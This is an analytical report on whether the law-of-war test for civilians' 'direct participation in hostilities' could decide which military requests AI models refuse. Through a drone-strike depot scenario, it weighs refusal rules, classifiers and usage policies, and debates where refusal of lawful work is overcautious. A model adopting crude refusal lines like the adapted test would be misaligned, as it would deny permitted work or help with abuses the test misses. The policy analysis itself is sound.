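# Direct participation in hostilities as a test for which military tasks AI models should refuse

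## When the law treats a civilian as taking part in the fighting

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, forbids the parties to an armed conflict to attack civilians, except those who take a direct part in hostilities. Lawyers have developed tests to distinguish direct participation from the looser support that almost any population gives its army in wartime. Developers of AI models face a similar question when they decide which military tasks their models should refuse. Suppose an army uses a general-purpose model. An officer in a drone unit uploads ten minutes of video and asks which of three trucks is the enemy's rocket launcher. The unit has an armed drone circling overhead and is waiting for the answer. The same afternoon, a supply clerk asks for a forecast of how many truck tyres the depots will need next year.

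Both requests help the same army fight the same war. A developer that wants its model to decline only some military work would presumably have it decline the officer's request first. It is unclear whether the legal tests can explain that choice or sort the many requests that fall between the two. Those requests are ordinary. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, the US military's AI systems are mostly narrow applications that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics.

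### Combatants, civilians and Article 51(3)

The legal rule depends on dividing people into civilians and combatants. *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949, requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish between the two at all times and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Combatants are the members of a party's armed forces, apart from medical personnel and chaplains. They have a right to take a direct part in hostilities, but the enemy may attack them at almost any time. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015) gives the examples of soldiers queuing for a meal, relaxing or asleep. The enemy may not attack combatants who are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight through surrender, capture or wounds.

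Civilians are, roughly, everyone else, and the Protocol adds that a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 51(3) then protects civilians from attack, except "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The rule reaches beyond the states that joined the treaty. *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law* points to the same rule in a study of customary law, the law that states create by following a practice out of a sense of obligation, and there it covers civil wars as well as wars between states. (The United States does not accept the article's wording as custom, but supports the principle behind it.)

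The phrase "for such time as" means that a civilian can be targeted only while she is taking part in the fighting, whereas a soldier can be targeted because he is a soldier. A shopkeeper who keeps lookout for an ambush tonight and opens her shop tomorrow has her protection back by morning, unless she has in effect joined an armed group as one of its fighters. The rule therefore requires a judgment about specific acts, which makes it tempting to borrow for AI, since a request to a model is also a request for a specific act.

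### What follows from taking part

*Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Melzer 2009), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives the fullest account of the consequences of taking part. While a civilian is directly participating, the enemy may attack her as if she were a combatant. The enemy also need not count harm to her when judging whether a strike on a nearby target would harm civilians excessively. But it may use no more force against her than a legitimate military purpose requires.

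A civilian who takes part in the fighting can also be prosecuted for it, possibly much later. In a war between states, combatants are immune from prosecution for lawful acts of war, so a captured soldier cannot be tried for having shot at enemy soldiers. Civilians lack this immunity, so a state that captures a civilian who took part may try her under its own criminal law for treason, arson or murder, even if she followed every rule of IHL while she fought.

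Taking part is not in itself a war crime, however. IHL "neither prohibits nor privileges" it, in Melzer's phrase, and he found that no international criminal tribunal's statute, from Nuremberg to the International Criminal Court, makes it an offence. A civilian commits a war crime by fighting in a forbidden way, such as by attacking other civilians or killing enemies who have surrendered. Some war crimes also involve no direct participation in hostilities. A guard who tortures a prisoner of war, for example, commits a war crime, but the prisoner is already in the guard's power and the abuse is not part of the fighting.

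The distinction between direct and indirect participation therefore doesn't separate wrong acts from right ones. A villager who spots targets for the artillery of an army defending his country is a direct participant, but he may have done nothing that IHL forbids. Anyone who wants to use the tests to decide what a model should refuse needs a separate reason why closeness to the fighting is grounds for refusal, and other rules for abuses, such as torture, that the tests leave out.

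### The Interpretive Guidance and its standing

The Geneva Conventions and their Additional Protocols do not define what it means to take a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC, a neutral humanitarian organisation with a mandate from states to promote understanding of IHL, worked with the TMC Asser Institute in The Hague to clarify the term. Between 2003 and 2008 they held five informal meetings, each with 40 to 50 legal experts from universities, armed forces, governments and non-governmental organisations, who attended in a private capacity. Nils Melzer, a legal adviser at the ICRC, ran the process from 2004 and wrote the resulting guidance, which the ICRC's Assembly adopted in February 2009.

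The Interpretive Guidance is not law, because only treaties and custom can bind states, as the ICRC's president acknowledged in the foreword. Only a competent court or the states acting together could issue a binding interpretation. Melzer drew on the experts' discussions but does not claim to speak for them, and the text does not necessarily reflect a majority view among them. The Interpretive Guidance has still been influential, though lawyers dispute its tests and the Department of Defense has not accepted significant parts of it as reflecting customary law.

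Melzer confines the Interpretive Guidance's conclusions to the conduct of hostilities, which in practice means the question of whom a party may attack. They are not meant to settle even closely related legal questions, such as how a party should treat people it detains. Which tasks AI models should refuse is a much more distant question, so the Guidance's reasoning can inform a rule on refusals, but the Guidance gives that rule no authority.

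### The three tests

An act counts as direct participation only if it passes all of the following tests:

1. *Threshold of harm.* The act must be likely to harm the military operations or military capacity of a party to the conflict. Failing that, it must be likely to kill or injure people, or destroy objects, that the law protects from direct attack.
2. *Direct causation.* There must be a direct causal link between the act and the likely harm, or between the harm and a coordinated military operation "of which that act constitutes an integral part".
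3. *Belligerent nexus.* The act must be "specifically designed" to do harm of that kind directly, and to do it in support of one party to the conflict and to the detriment of another.

Tapping the phone lines of the enemy's high command meets the threshold of harm, although nobody gets hurt. If the harm is military, its size hardly matters. The harm also doesn't have to occur if it could reasonably be expected from the act, so a saboteur whose charge fails to go off has still crossed the threshold. The bar is higher for acts that involve no military harm. Shelling a village meets it, but cutting off a town's electricity does not if this has no effect on anyone's military operations, even where IHL forbids the act and the townspeople suffer badly. A civilian who refuses to work as an army's scout also stays below the threshold, whatever her motive, because failing to help an army is different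 from harming it.

The requirement of belligerent nexus separates acts that are part of the war from other violence and disorder around it. In Melzer's example, refugees who crowd a road and hold up an army's advance may do it real military harm, but their act lacks the nexus because they are only trying to get away. If villagers block the same road to help insurgents escape government troops, their act has the nexus. The test depends on the purpose one can infer from the act and its circumstances, and mostly not on the person's state of mind, so people whom an army forces to take part can still lose their protection. Melzer makes an exception for extreme cases, such as a driver who doesn't know that his vehicle contains a remote-controlled bomb. The driver keeps his protection on the ground that he is not really performing the hostile act.

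A civilian's act must meet every test to count as direct participation in hostilities. A robber who shoots a soldier during a bank raid meets two of them by directly causing military harm, but dealing with him is still a job for the police.

### How direct causation works

The second test causes most of the difficulty. Nearly everyone who works in a wartime economy contributes something to the harm its army does, so a standard as loose as "materially facilitating harm" would strip large parts of the population of their protection from attack. Melzer therefore requires that the act bring about the harm in one causal step. Firing a rifle meets this requirement, but making one does not, because someone else still has to fire it.

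The one-step rule excludes capacity-building, meaning work that maintains or increases a party's general ability to fight. This includes supplying an army with electricity, fuel, building materials or financial services, as well as scientific research and weapon design. Producing and transporting weapons normally count too, as do recruiting troops and giving them general training. All of this work is indirect, even though it may matter enormously to the outcome of a war.

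Applied strictly, though, the one-step rule would also excuse most of the people who carry out a modern attack. In Melzer's example of a strike by an unmanned aircraft, computer specialists fly the aircraft by remote control, other people illuminate the target, and the crews of other aircraft collect data. Someone controls the firing of the missiles, radio operators pass on orders, and a commander oversees the operation. Only a few of them do anything that would cause the harm by itself. Melzer still counts the entire group as direct participants, and it would be odd to call the person who illuminates the target a bystander.

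Under the integral-part rule, an act that does not cause the harm on its own still satisfies direct causation if it forms an integral part of a concrete and coordinated tactical operation that does. Identifying and marking targets can qualify, as can analysing tactical intelligence and sending it to the attacking force, or instructing troops for a particular operation. Because the operation must be concrete, training soldiers in general is only capacity-building, whereas training a team for one attack that its commanders have already decided on is part of that attack.

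An act is direct if it would cause the harm in one step, or if it is part of a particular operation that would. An act that only makes the army better able to mount some later, unspecified operation does not count as direct.

Melzer rejects two simpler tests for direct participation. One is whether the harm could have happened without the act. An army cannot fight without food, money and ammunition, but the people who provide them contribute only indirectly. One of several lookouts at an ambush takes a direct part, even if the others would have managed alone.

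Nearness to the fighting in time or place can also be a hint, but it doesn't decide whether an act is direct participation. A mine may kill months after someone laid it, and a missile may hit a target a continent away from the person who launched it, yet both acts cause the harm directly. A cook who feeds troops at the front during a battle is not participating directly. Melzer applies the same reasoning to preparations. Loading bombs onto an aircraft for an attack in the area of hostilities is direct participation, even if the aircraft leaves the next day, flies a great distance and the target is chosen only after it takes off. Moving bombs from a factory to storage for unspecified future use is indirect. The loading case stretches the idea of a specific operation further than one might expect, since it seems to be enough that the bombs are for a particular mission, even if nobody yet knows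 what they will hit.

The answers would be fairly easy if people were doing the work in the opening example. An analyst who picked out the launcher for the waiting drone would be identifying a target for an operation already in progress, much like the members of Melzer's drone crew. The clerk who forecasts tyre demand would only be maintaining capacity, even though an army without tyres would soon stop moving.

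### Where a model's help can be stopped

A developer that did not want its model to do the analyst's job could train the model to decline the drone officer's request, which is a refusal in the strict sense. It could also run a classifier, a separate program that reads requests or answers and blocks the ones it flags, including some that the model would not have refused. Or it could ban the use in writing, either in a usage policy (its published rules for customers) or in a contract with a particular customer. A written ban does not block requests, but it gives the developer grounds to cut the customer off once it finds out.

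OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), a statement about supplying models to the US Department of Defense (the Department of War) for classified work, includes all of these. The company says that it is not providing models without safety training and that it will run and update classifiers itself. The contract allows use for "all lawful purposes" but rules out some uses, including having the system independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

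These arrangements differ in what they depend on and in how much of the situation they can take into account. OpenAI attributes its ability to check on use to running its models only in the cloud, on a system it operates. Once a customer runs a model on its own machines, the developer may no longer have a working classifier, leaving only the model's training and the written terms. A contract can name the customer and the purpose, which a model often cannot verify from the text of a request. Yet the legal tests depend on facts of this kind: whether there is a particular attack, who is carrying it out, and against whom. If the drone officer asks only which of the three trucks has launch tubes on its back, without mentioning the drone, the model has very little information for applying those tests.

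## Turning the three tests into questions about a request to a model

The legal tests apply to what a person does. To use them to decide what a model should refuse, a developer would have to apply them to what the model produces, such as a set of coordinates, a translation or a timetable. The adapted test below rewords each element for that purpose. It is a hypothetical test written for this report, not an existing rule.

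1. *Harm.* Would use of the output probably harm a party's military operations or capacity? Failing that, would it probably kill or injure people, or destroy objects, that the law protects from attack?
2. *Causation.* Would the harm follow from that use in one step? If not, is the output an integral part of a specific operation, planned or under way, that would cause the harm directly?
3. *Nexus.* Is the output designed to help one party to an armed conflict by harming another?

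The model would decline a request only if the answer on every element is yes.

A model that only writes text or reads images rarely causes harm in one step, because someone else still has to act on its output, for instance by launching a drone. The one-step rule matters when the model itself acts, such as by running commands on an enemy's network. For other requests, causation depends on whether the output is part of a particular operation.

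### Similar proposals

Nobody seems to have published this test, but *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Tan, 2026) comes close. It applies the causation requirement to civilians who attack computer networks with the help of AI. In its simplest scenario, a volunteer has a commercial model draft an attack script, then edits it and launches the attack himself. The paper concludes that the volunteer causes the harm directly and that the model only contributes to the content of his act. It considers whether the volunteer loses his protection, but not whether the model should have written the script.

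Other proposals sort requests by whether the act would be legal. Shany (2026), in *In Claude We Trust?*, suggests that Anthropic's "constitution", which describes how its model Claude should behave, should require any use in armed conflict to comply with the core principles of IHL and should flag precautions such as verifying a target in real time before recommending an attack. *From Rogue to Safe AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave eight models prompts that explicitly asked for help with violations of IHL and counted the refusals. A model could help with every stage of a lawful strike under either standard, but under the adapted test it would decline some of that work.

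### Six requests about one depot

Suppose an army plans to attack an enemy ammunition depot with drones at dawn. During the day before, its staff send six requests to a general-purpose model.

| Request | Harm | Causation | Nexus | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise published doctrine on attacking supply depots | Unlikely | No | No | Answer |
| Forecast next year's spare parts for the drone fleet | Eventually | No, capacity-building | Doubtful | Answer |
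| Translate a ten-year-old archive of intercepted radio messages | Possibly | No, unless the planners need it for this strike | Depends on the use | Answer, with some doubt |
| Locate the depot in today's satellite imagery | Yes | Yes, as part of the strike | Yes | Decline |
| Work out the order and timing of the launches | Yes | Yes, as part of the strike | Yes | Decline |
| Estimate how many civilians the strike would kill or injure | Yes, through the strike | Probably | Doubtful | Unclear |

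In *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, Sari and Evans (2026) think a system that does work like the spare-parts forecast, such as optimising supply chains or scheduling vehicle maintenance, is unlikely to engage any rule of the law of war, while one that nominates targets almost certainly will. But a small change to the request can change that assessment. If a technician asks which parts would get twelve grounded drones flying by dawn for a planned strike, the work is part of that strike, for the same reason that Melzer counts loading bombs for a particular mission as direct participation.

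The archive is harder, because the wording of the request may be the same whatever its purpose. A historian on the army's staff may want the messages translated to study the enemy's habits, while a planner may want them translated because they mention where the depot's guards sleep. In the planner's case, the translation gives the attacking force tactical intelligence. In *International Humanitarian Law and the Growing Involvement of Civilians in Cyber Operations*, a joint report of the ICRC and the Geneva Academy, Greipl, D'Cunha and colleagues (2025) discuss civilians who pass information to armies. They expect that it will be difficult in practice to find out whether a given piece of information is needed or used for targeting. This is even harder for a model that sees only the messages.

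The estimate of civilian harm exposes a fault in the adapted test. IHL forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, so the officers need some estimate before they may launch. Making it is arguably as much a part of the operation as finding the depot. The nexus is doubtful, because the purpose is to limit harm and a high figure might stop the strike, but one could also argue that a low figure helps it go ahead. If the model declines, the officers may guess, and a bad guess would put the people living near the depot at risk. A developer that adopted the test would have good reason to make an exception for these estimates, though an army could also use quick estimates to approve more strikes.

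In the depot example, the causation element excludes nearly all the requests that don't count as direct participation. The harm element excludes little, because any military harm counts, however small. Greipl and colleagues report a similar worry that a wide variety of civilian cyber activities could be thought to meet the legal threshold itself. The nexus element also excludes little when the user is an army at war.

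Causation depends on what counts as a specific operation, and lawyers disagree about that. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, points out that much of the law of targeting is open to interpretation, while AI systems used for targeting need precise parameters, so engineers have to convert qualitative judgements into quantitative ones. A developer could avoid that conversion by giving a language model the adapted test in words, but the test would still be vague, and the model would resolve the vagueness case by case in ways the developer might not foresee.

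### Where the borrowed tests fit badly

The legal tests classify people rather than model outputs. This difference matters less for the tests' elements, which apply to specific acts, than for the consequences of meeting them. An analyst who uses a model to find the depot is taking part in hostilities, but the model has no civilian protection to lose. Several features of the legal tests exist only because a person's life depends on the result.

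One such feature is the rule that soldiers who are unsure whether a civilian is taking part must presume that she is not. The rule exists because a mistake may kill someone who should have been safe. If a developer copied it, its model would answer every ambiguous request, including the one for the archive. But wrongly declining to translate an archive mostly delays an officer, while wrongly agreeing may help to kill someone. A developer therefore needs its own rule for doubtful cases, and it could reasonably be more cautious about the imagery than about the archive.

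Where to draw the line between direct and indirect participation raises the same problem. The law stops at one causal step because a looser standard would expose much of the population to attack. This humanitarian reason does not apply to a developer whose model declines everything that materially helps an army. The developer would lose business and the army would lose a useful tool, but the refusals would not expose anyone to attack. Someone who wants a model to decline the launch sequence but accept the parts forecast needs another reason to treat them differently.

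The legal tests also apply only in armed conflict. Suppose a man asks a model to find his former business partner's house in aerial photographs so that he can kill him. The request meets the elements of harm and causation but fails on nexus, since the killing would have nothing to do with a war. The model should still decline. Failing the adapted test means only that the test gives no reason to refuse, and the developer's ordinary rules against helping with violence must stay in place.

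Those rules remain necessary in wartime. Weapon design normally counts as capacity-building, so the adapted test alone would let a model help an army design a nerve agent. Greipl and colleagues apply the same reasoning to software. They compare producing and selling malware to manufacturing munitions, and conclude that it is not direct participation. A developer may have excellent reasons to refuse malware requests, but those reasons have to come from outside these tests.

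### Who may be attacked and what is wrong

The most serious objection to borrowing the tests is that they determine whom an enemy may attack, not whether anyone has done wrong. Melzer writes that loss of protection is "not a sanction for criminal behaviour" but a consequence of military necessity. A model applying the adapted test would refuse to help soldiers find an ammunition depot, even though the law allows them to attack it.

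The adapted test would also miss much that the law forbids, including serious violations of IHL such as hostage-taking and the torture of prisoners. A model that followed only this test would refuse to locate the depot but might agree to draw up a list of people to take hostage.

A model could instead refuse whatever is unlawful, or judge its help by what it knows about the user's crime, as the law of complicity does. A legality standard would handle the hostages better, but it would require far more information about attacks. To decide whether the depot strike is lawful, a model would need to know who lives nearby, how much the ammunition matters and how else it could be destroyed. Sari and Evans add that many rules of IHL are deliberately general, and that long-standing disagreements about their meaning remain unresolved.

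The adapted test requires fewer facts because one can apply it without deciding whether the strike is proportionate. It works best as a limit on the role that general models play in attacks, whichever side is in the right. Models would still need rules against helping with war crimes, because this limit cannot replace them. Another drawback is that a country defending itself against an invasion would lose the model's help with targeting, just as the invader would.

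Some critics doubt that developers should set such limits at all. An article in The Wire objects that by training its model to refuse autonomous targeting requests, Anthropic is making a judgement about permissible force that states used to make through treaties. The objection has some weight where an army depends on very few suppliers. But a refusal doesn't bind the army as a treaty would, because the army may still strike the depot using its own analysts or another company's model. Companies that sell to armies have to decide what to offer anyway, and accepting every lawful use is also a judgement about force.

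### Human responsibility for killing

If the depot strike is lawful, a developer needs some reason to keep its model out of it, and one possible reason is that people should remain responsible for killing. Lewis and Sweeney (2025) argue in *Exercising Cognitive Agency* that IHL already assumes something like this. They say that only human beings can carry out a state's legal duties in war, and that they must do so through a "conscientious and intentional operation of mind". For example, someone has to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the value of the depot. If a model has supplied the location, the launch plan and the casualty estimate, the officer in charge may have little left to do except approve the strike. Shany worries that people could then deflect responsibility onto the technology.

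It doesn't follow that the model should refuse. An officer who receives coordinates from a model can compare them with the image and decide whether to attack, much as she would with a report from a junior analyst. Sari and Evans stress that people who delegate tasks to machines keep their legal duties. Lewis and Sweeney think states may have to limit or prohibit some uses of AI, but they leave open how far the people responsible may rely on it.

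Their argument also singles out different requests than the adapted test does. Judging whether civilian harm would be excessive is a legal duty, so the argument applies strongly to the casualty estimate, for which the adapted test gives an unclear result. It applies much less to the order of the launches, which the model would decline under the test. Concern for human responsibility mainly supports requiring a particular person to check the output and make the decision. Refusal makes sense where nobody will do this, such as when the coordinates go straight to the drones.

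### Unreliable output

A second reason to refuse is that the model may be wrong. An error in the parts forecast causes a shortage, which someone corrects by ordering more. If the model mistakes a grain store for the depot, people may die within hours. The closer a task is to the strike, the fewer people are likely to examine the result before it does harm, and those who do may trust it too much, a tendency Vestner discusses as automation bias. The risk of error, unlike the purpose of protecting civilians from attack, therefore makes closeness to the fighting somewhat relevant to what a model should do.

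There are specific reasons to doubt models in this setting. Sari and Evans note that a system may perform badly where conditions differ from its training data, and that an enemy can exploit the way it recognises patterns. Operators often cannot tell how it reached its answer. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) adds that developers set most of their own safety standards, and that the tests they use to decide whether a model is safe to sell do not cover international law or support for military decisions. Outside researchers have begun to test these areas. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), for instance, assesses models' targeting behaviour against IHL and a US military concept for limiting civilian casualties.

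But reliability varies between models and tasks and changes over time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that use should match what a model can "reliably and responsibly do", according to Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026). On that view, concern for civilians would count in favour of using a model if trials showed that it found depots more accurately than tired analysts. Indirect work can also go badly wrong. A mistranslated place name in the old archive might sit in a database for years and then lead to a missile strike on the wrong town. Unreliability is thus a good reason to decline target-finding until someone has tested the model on it under realistic conditions, but a weak reason to permanently ban everything that counts as direct participation.

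### Technology companies as targets

The remaining reason is the provider's own safety. On 1 March 2026, during the war the United States and Israel had begun against Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was also damaged, possibly by a drone that hit nearby. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes this as the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting such commercial data centres. People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps. SMEX reports that later attacks did further damage in Bahrain and that Amazon expected full repairs to take months. On 31 March Iran's Revolutionary Guards named eighteen American technology companies as "legitimate targets" and told their employees to evacuate.

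The original legal tests apply to employees without adaptation. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Who Are Legitimate Targets in Modern Armed Conflicts?* (2026), Feyza Gül Keskin Kalyon applies them to Palantir, whose Maven system helps the US military identify targets. Keskin Kalyon concludes that most of its staff keep their protection, including engineers who work on general AI infrastructure. Those who help operate Maven in the campaign against Iran may lose it while they do so, even if they don't know which strikes will follow. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) warns that an aggressive adversary could go further and claim that employees who refine target-finding models are direct participants.

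A refusal by the model would do little to protect these employees. If an officer asks a general model to find the depot, nobody at the company has to know about the request, let alone take part in the strike. The danger arises when employees themselves work on operations, for instance by configuring software for a targeting team, and the company can address it by deciding what work its staff do.

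A data centre is an object, so a different rule governs it. It becomes a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage. *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, by Schmitt and Klonowska in Just Security, explains that a centre's status depends on its use, not on the company's contracts. A centre that currently runs military AI can qualify, but merely having trained a model before the war is not enough. Schmitt and Klonowska found no public information on whether any army was using the centres that Iran hit. If no army was using them or was almost certain to do so in future, the strikes were unlawful.

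Under the US Department of Defense's manual, an object's contribution to military action "need not be 'direct' or 'proximate'", but an International Law Association study group requires a close link between the object and the fighting. Under the US standard, a building might qualify as a military objective because an army runs its supply planning there. Even if a model refused to find depots, forecasting spare parts for drones could therefore still expose its data centre to attack.

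Lawyers also disagree about how backup sites affect the advantage gained from an attack. Greipl and colleagues suggest that an attacker may struggle to show a definite advantage if the work can move immediately to another site. UNIDIR holds that the assessment must disregard backup sites, and Schmitt and Klonowska think an advantage would remain, though perhaps a small one.

Hickey and colleagues recommend that companies consider publishing the "red lines" they will not cross for government customers, partly to signal that their employees are not participating. A refusal rule could be one of those lines. It would help only if the enemy believed it and cared whether the employees were participating, and the Iranian list, which included Intel and Tesla, gives reason to doubt that. Greipl and colleagues recommend separating the systems that armies use from those that serve civilians where feasible,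 though this can be expensive and is sometimes technically impossible. Still, a provider worried about its civilian customers would probably protect them better by moving the army's work to another building than by having its model refuse to find the depot.

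## Ammunition drivers and bomb-makers: logistics and the dispute among lawyers

At the first of the ICRC's expert meetings, in 2003, the lawyers began with examples of what civilians do in wartime. Michael Schmitt (2010) recalls in *Deconstructing Direct Participation in Hostilities* that they soon agreed on many, for instance that sabotaging lines of communication was direct participation and that working in a canteen or a munitions factory was not. But they could not agree about a civilian who drives an ammunition truck in a combat zone. Everyone accepted that the enemy could attack the truck. Some thought the enemy could also attack the driver when he was away from the truck. Others thought he kept his full protection, so anyone planning to hit the truck would have to weigh his likely death against the military gain.

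Supply work is a large part of what an army could give a general model to do. The model could plan truck routes, order shells and schedule repairs, though it wouldn't drive the trucks. The lawyers' arguments about drivers and bomb-makers are the nearest thing to a guide on which of those jobs would count as direct participation in hostilities.

### The driver and the bomb-maker

In the ICRC's Interpretive Guidance, Melzer argues that whether an ammunition driver is taking a direct part in hostilities depends on where he is going. A civilian who brings ammunition to an active firing position at the front line almost certainly is, because the delivery is an integral part of combat already under way. If he takes the same ammunition from a factory to a port, for shipment to a storehouse in the conflict zone, he is too far removed from any particular use of it and keeps his protection from attack.

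Most real deliveries, such as a run from the storehouse to a brigade's depot well behind the guns, fall between these two. Melzer leaves them to the general tests, and courts and governments have reached different answers. In 2007 a US military commission found that Salim Hamdan, captured near Kandahar while driving two surface-to-air missiles towards a battle, had participated directly. It relied on how close he was to the fighting and on his earlier deliveries to Taliban and al-Qaeda fighters. It also noted that only the United States and its partners had aircraft for the missiles to hit. The British military manual, by contrast, states that civilians driving military transport vehicles are not taking a direct part, and does not distinguish between destinations.

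Melzer treats bombs much like trucks. Planting or detonating an improvised explosive device is direct participation, whereas assembling it in a workshop, storing it, or buying and smuggling its parts is indirect, even if an unbroken chain of events leads from the workshop to the explosion. Under the integral-part rule, though, someone who builds a bomb for tonight's attack on a particular convoy could be a direct participant. Lawyers disagree about workshops that make bombs for unspecified future attacks.

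The experts also disagreed about that workshop. All of them considered industrial weapons production indirect, but some thought bomb-making by an armed group could amount to preparing a concrete operation. According to Schmitt, nearly all the experts who had military experience or served governments at war wanted to count it as direct participation. Whichever side is right, a developer's ordinary safety rules would rule out explaining how to build a bomb. The dispute matters more for related tasks, such as ordering parts or distributing finished drones to units that will use them soon but have not yet chosen targets.

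### Helping one side or harming the other

Schmitt took part in the ICRC's project throughout and became one of its main critics. His general complaint is that the three tests leave out too much. The threshold of harm covers damage to the enemy, or to protected people and objects, but not work that strengthens one's own side. He gives the example of civilians who dig defences at a base that is certain to be attacked, or who repair a bombed runway at a forward airfield. Their work plainly affects the fighting, but it would be hard to trace to any particular loss on the other side. Schmitt adds that war is usually a zero-sum game, so the distinction between helping one side and harming the other is somewhat artificial.

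Melzer answered his critics in a 2010 article, and Bosch (2014) sets out his replies in *The International Humanitarian Law Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*. Melzer warned that a looser threshold would remove protection from a wide range of support workers and undermine the distinction between direct participation and mere involvement in the war effort.

Schmitt had anticipated this worry. An act must pass every test to count as direct participation, so he would count benefits under the first test and rely on the causation test to exclude remote contributions. The disagreement is also narrower than Schmitt's examples suggest. Melzer assigns airport repairs to the general war effort only when they are done "outside the context of concrete military operations", so repairing a runway for a raid planned for the next morning could already count as direct participation.

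If a developer widened the harm element of the adapted test to include benefits, few answers would change, because almost any military harm already satisfies that element. The answer to a request to plan the rescue of a pilot downed behind enemy lines might change. Bosch lists the rescue of aircrew among acts that fall short of the threshold of harm. Schmitt would count it as meeting the threshold, citing a 1980 US Air Force handbook under which civilians who rescued enemy airmen were open to attack. Under his version, the model would decline to help plan the rescue, and it is hard to see why a developer would want that.

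### One causal step or an integral part

Schmitt's second objection is that the one-step rule, taken literally, would exclude acts that everybody regards as direct. A civilian who watches enemy positions on the battlefield takes a direct part, yet someone may have to combine her report with other intelligence, analyse it and send it to the troops before it leads to any harm. Melzer covers such cases with the integral-part rule, which Schmitt thinks should replace the one-step rule and also apply to people who act alone.

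Schmitt counts assembling a roadside bomb as direct participation if an attack is almost certain to follow soon and fairly near, even if nobody has chosen a road. He also makes the practical argument that an army that finds the workshop may have no later chance to stop the attack, because insurgents plant their bombs in secret. He would include people who buy materials for suicide vests, and those who teach a bomber to use one, since bombers get that training only shortly before they attack. But he excludes workers in an ammunition factory far from the battlefield, even if trucks take what they make straight to the front.

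Melzer replied that this test would cover any act with a causal link to the harm, however remote. He expected it to produce targeting policies "prone to error, arbitrariness, and abuse", and he saw no sign that states accepted it as law.

Melzer's criticism is a little unfair to Schmitt, whose treatment of the factory workers shows that he does not count every causal link. But Schmitt never says how soon or how near an attack has to be, and at the end of his article he wants participation to extend "as far up and downstream as there is a causal link", which is roughly what Melzer accuses him of. He bases his limit on the factory's distance from the fighting and on what its workers know about where their shells will go. Those are awkward grounds in a war where a workshop in a distant city can assemble drones to order for a named unit.

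Melzer's main worry about Schmitt's wider test is that it would expose more people to attack. A refusal exposes nobody to attack, so a developer could adopt the test without that problem. But Melzer's point about remoteness still applies to AI models. A model that refused every request with a causal link to an attack would have to refuse to help the clerk with his tyre forecast, and the test would no longer separate requests to refuse from requests to accept.

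Schmitt and Melzer also disagree about nexus and about doubtful cases. Schmitt would count an act as direct participation if it either supports one party or harms another, because some groups, such as Shia militias in Iraq, fought to replace the government and opposed both sides. Melzer objected that armies could then use military force against criminals with no connection to the war. In doubtful cases, Schmitt would find direct participation. He argues that a civilian whose conduct is ambiguous has chosen to get involved, so she should bear the risk of a mistake rather than the soldiers she endangers. He thinks the rule would also encourage other civilians to stay away from the conflict. Melzer called the rule contrary to basic provisions of IHL and said that neither state practice nor case law supported it, although Israel's Supreme Court had quoted Schmitt's argument in 2006.

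Melzer seems to have the stronger argument about soldiers, but Schmitt's presumption is more plausible for a model because a model's mistaken refusals do less harm.

### Irregular fighters and the revolving door

Other critics focused more on whom the enemy may attack than on which acts count as direct participation. Under the Interpretive Guidance, a member of an organised armed group loses protection for as long as he has a "continuous combat function", meaning that his regular role is to prepare, carry out or command hostile acts. The group's cook and bookkeeper remain civilians, whereas a soldier who cooks for a national army is a combatant.

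Kenneth Watkin, a brigadier-general who took part in the expert meetings, thought this gave irregular forces an unfair advantage. He would extend the continuous loss of protection to everyone who performs a support function for an armed group, including unarmed cooks and administrators. He also argued that the causation test undervalues logistics and leaves an army reacting to individual acts when it should be dealing with the enemy's capacity to plan and mount future attacks.

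Melzer replied that the inequality comes from treaties and custom, which protect civilians until they take a direct part in hostilities. He also expected it to make little practical difference, because cooks in most armed groups also do some of the fighting, and armies train and arm nearly all their members and expect them to fight if the enemy appears.

Bill Boothby, another of the experts, concentrated on the words "for such time as". Critics call the result a "revolving door", the American lawyer W. Hays Parks's phrase, because a civilian can regain protection after every attack. Boothby argued that anyone who takes part persistently or regularly should lose protection between attacks too. He also found Melzer's account of preparation, deployment and return too restrictive. Melzer answered that Boothby had given soldiers no reliable way to tell repeated from sporadic participation. He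 thought that regular participants would usually belong to an armed group, and that the police could deal with the rest between attacks.

A request to a model has no status or membership, so the adapted test has no equivalent for most of this. But Boothby's argument suggests that a developer might also decline maintenance questions from an account that has asked for strike plans every night for a week. Melzer's practical objection is weaker here because the developer may have a record of the account's earlier requests, though the model often won't if it sees only the current conversation.

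### Parks and the authority of the ICRC

Parks objected to the project more basically. His 2010 article, subtitled "No Mandate, No Expertise, and Legally Incorrect", attacked the part of the Interpretive Guidance that limits the force an army may use against a person it may lawfully attack. According to Sean Watts in the Lieber Institute's *Hays Parks and Direct Participation in Hostilities*, Parks held that a person's direct participation is enough to justify lethal force, and that soldiers need not ask whether they could capture her instead. He thought the ICRC had borrowed the limit from human rights law and policing, and that soldiers who paused to apply it in combat might die.

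Parks and many other experts withdrew from the project. Schmitt, who also had his name removed, writes that so many asked for this that the ICRC published the text without naming any participants. Melzer's general answer was that he had resisted proposals from both extremes and produced a neutral and balanced reading of the law. *ICRC Guidance on Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2010), by another person involved in the discussions, argues that the ICRC was entitled to issue its own interpretation once it was clear the experts would not agree.

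The two positions are compatible, since governments can decline to follow the ICRC's reading. The argument about authority matters less to a developer than to an army. But if a company tells the Pentagon it is refusing a task because international law classes it as direct participation, it should expect the Pentagon's lawyers to disagree.

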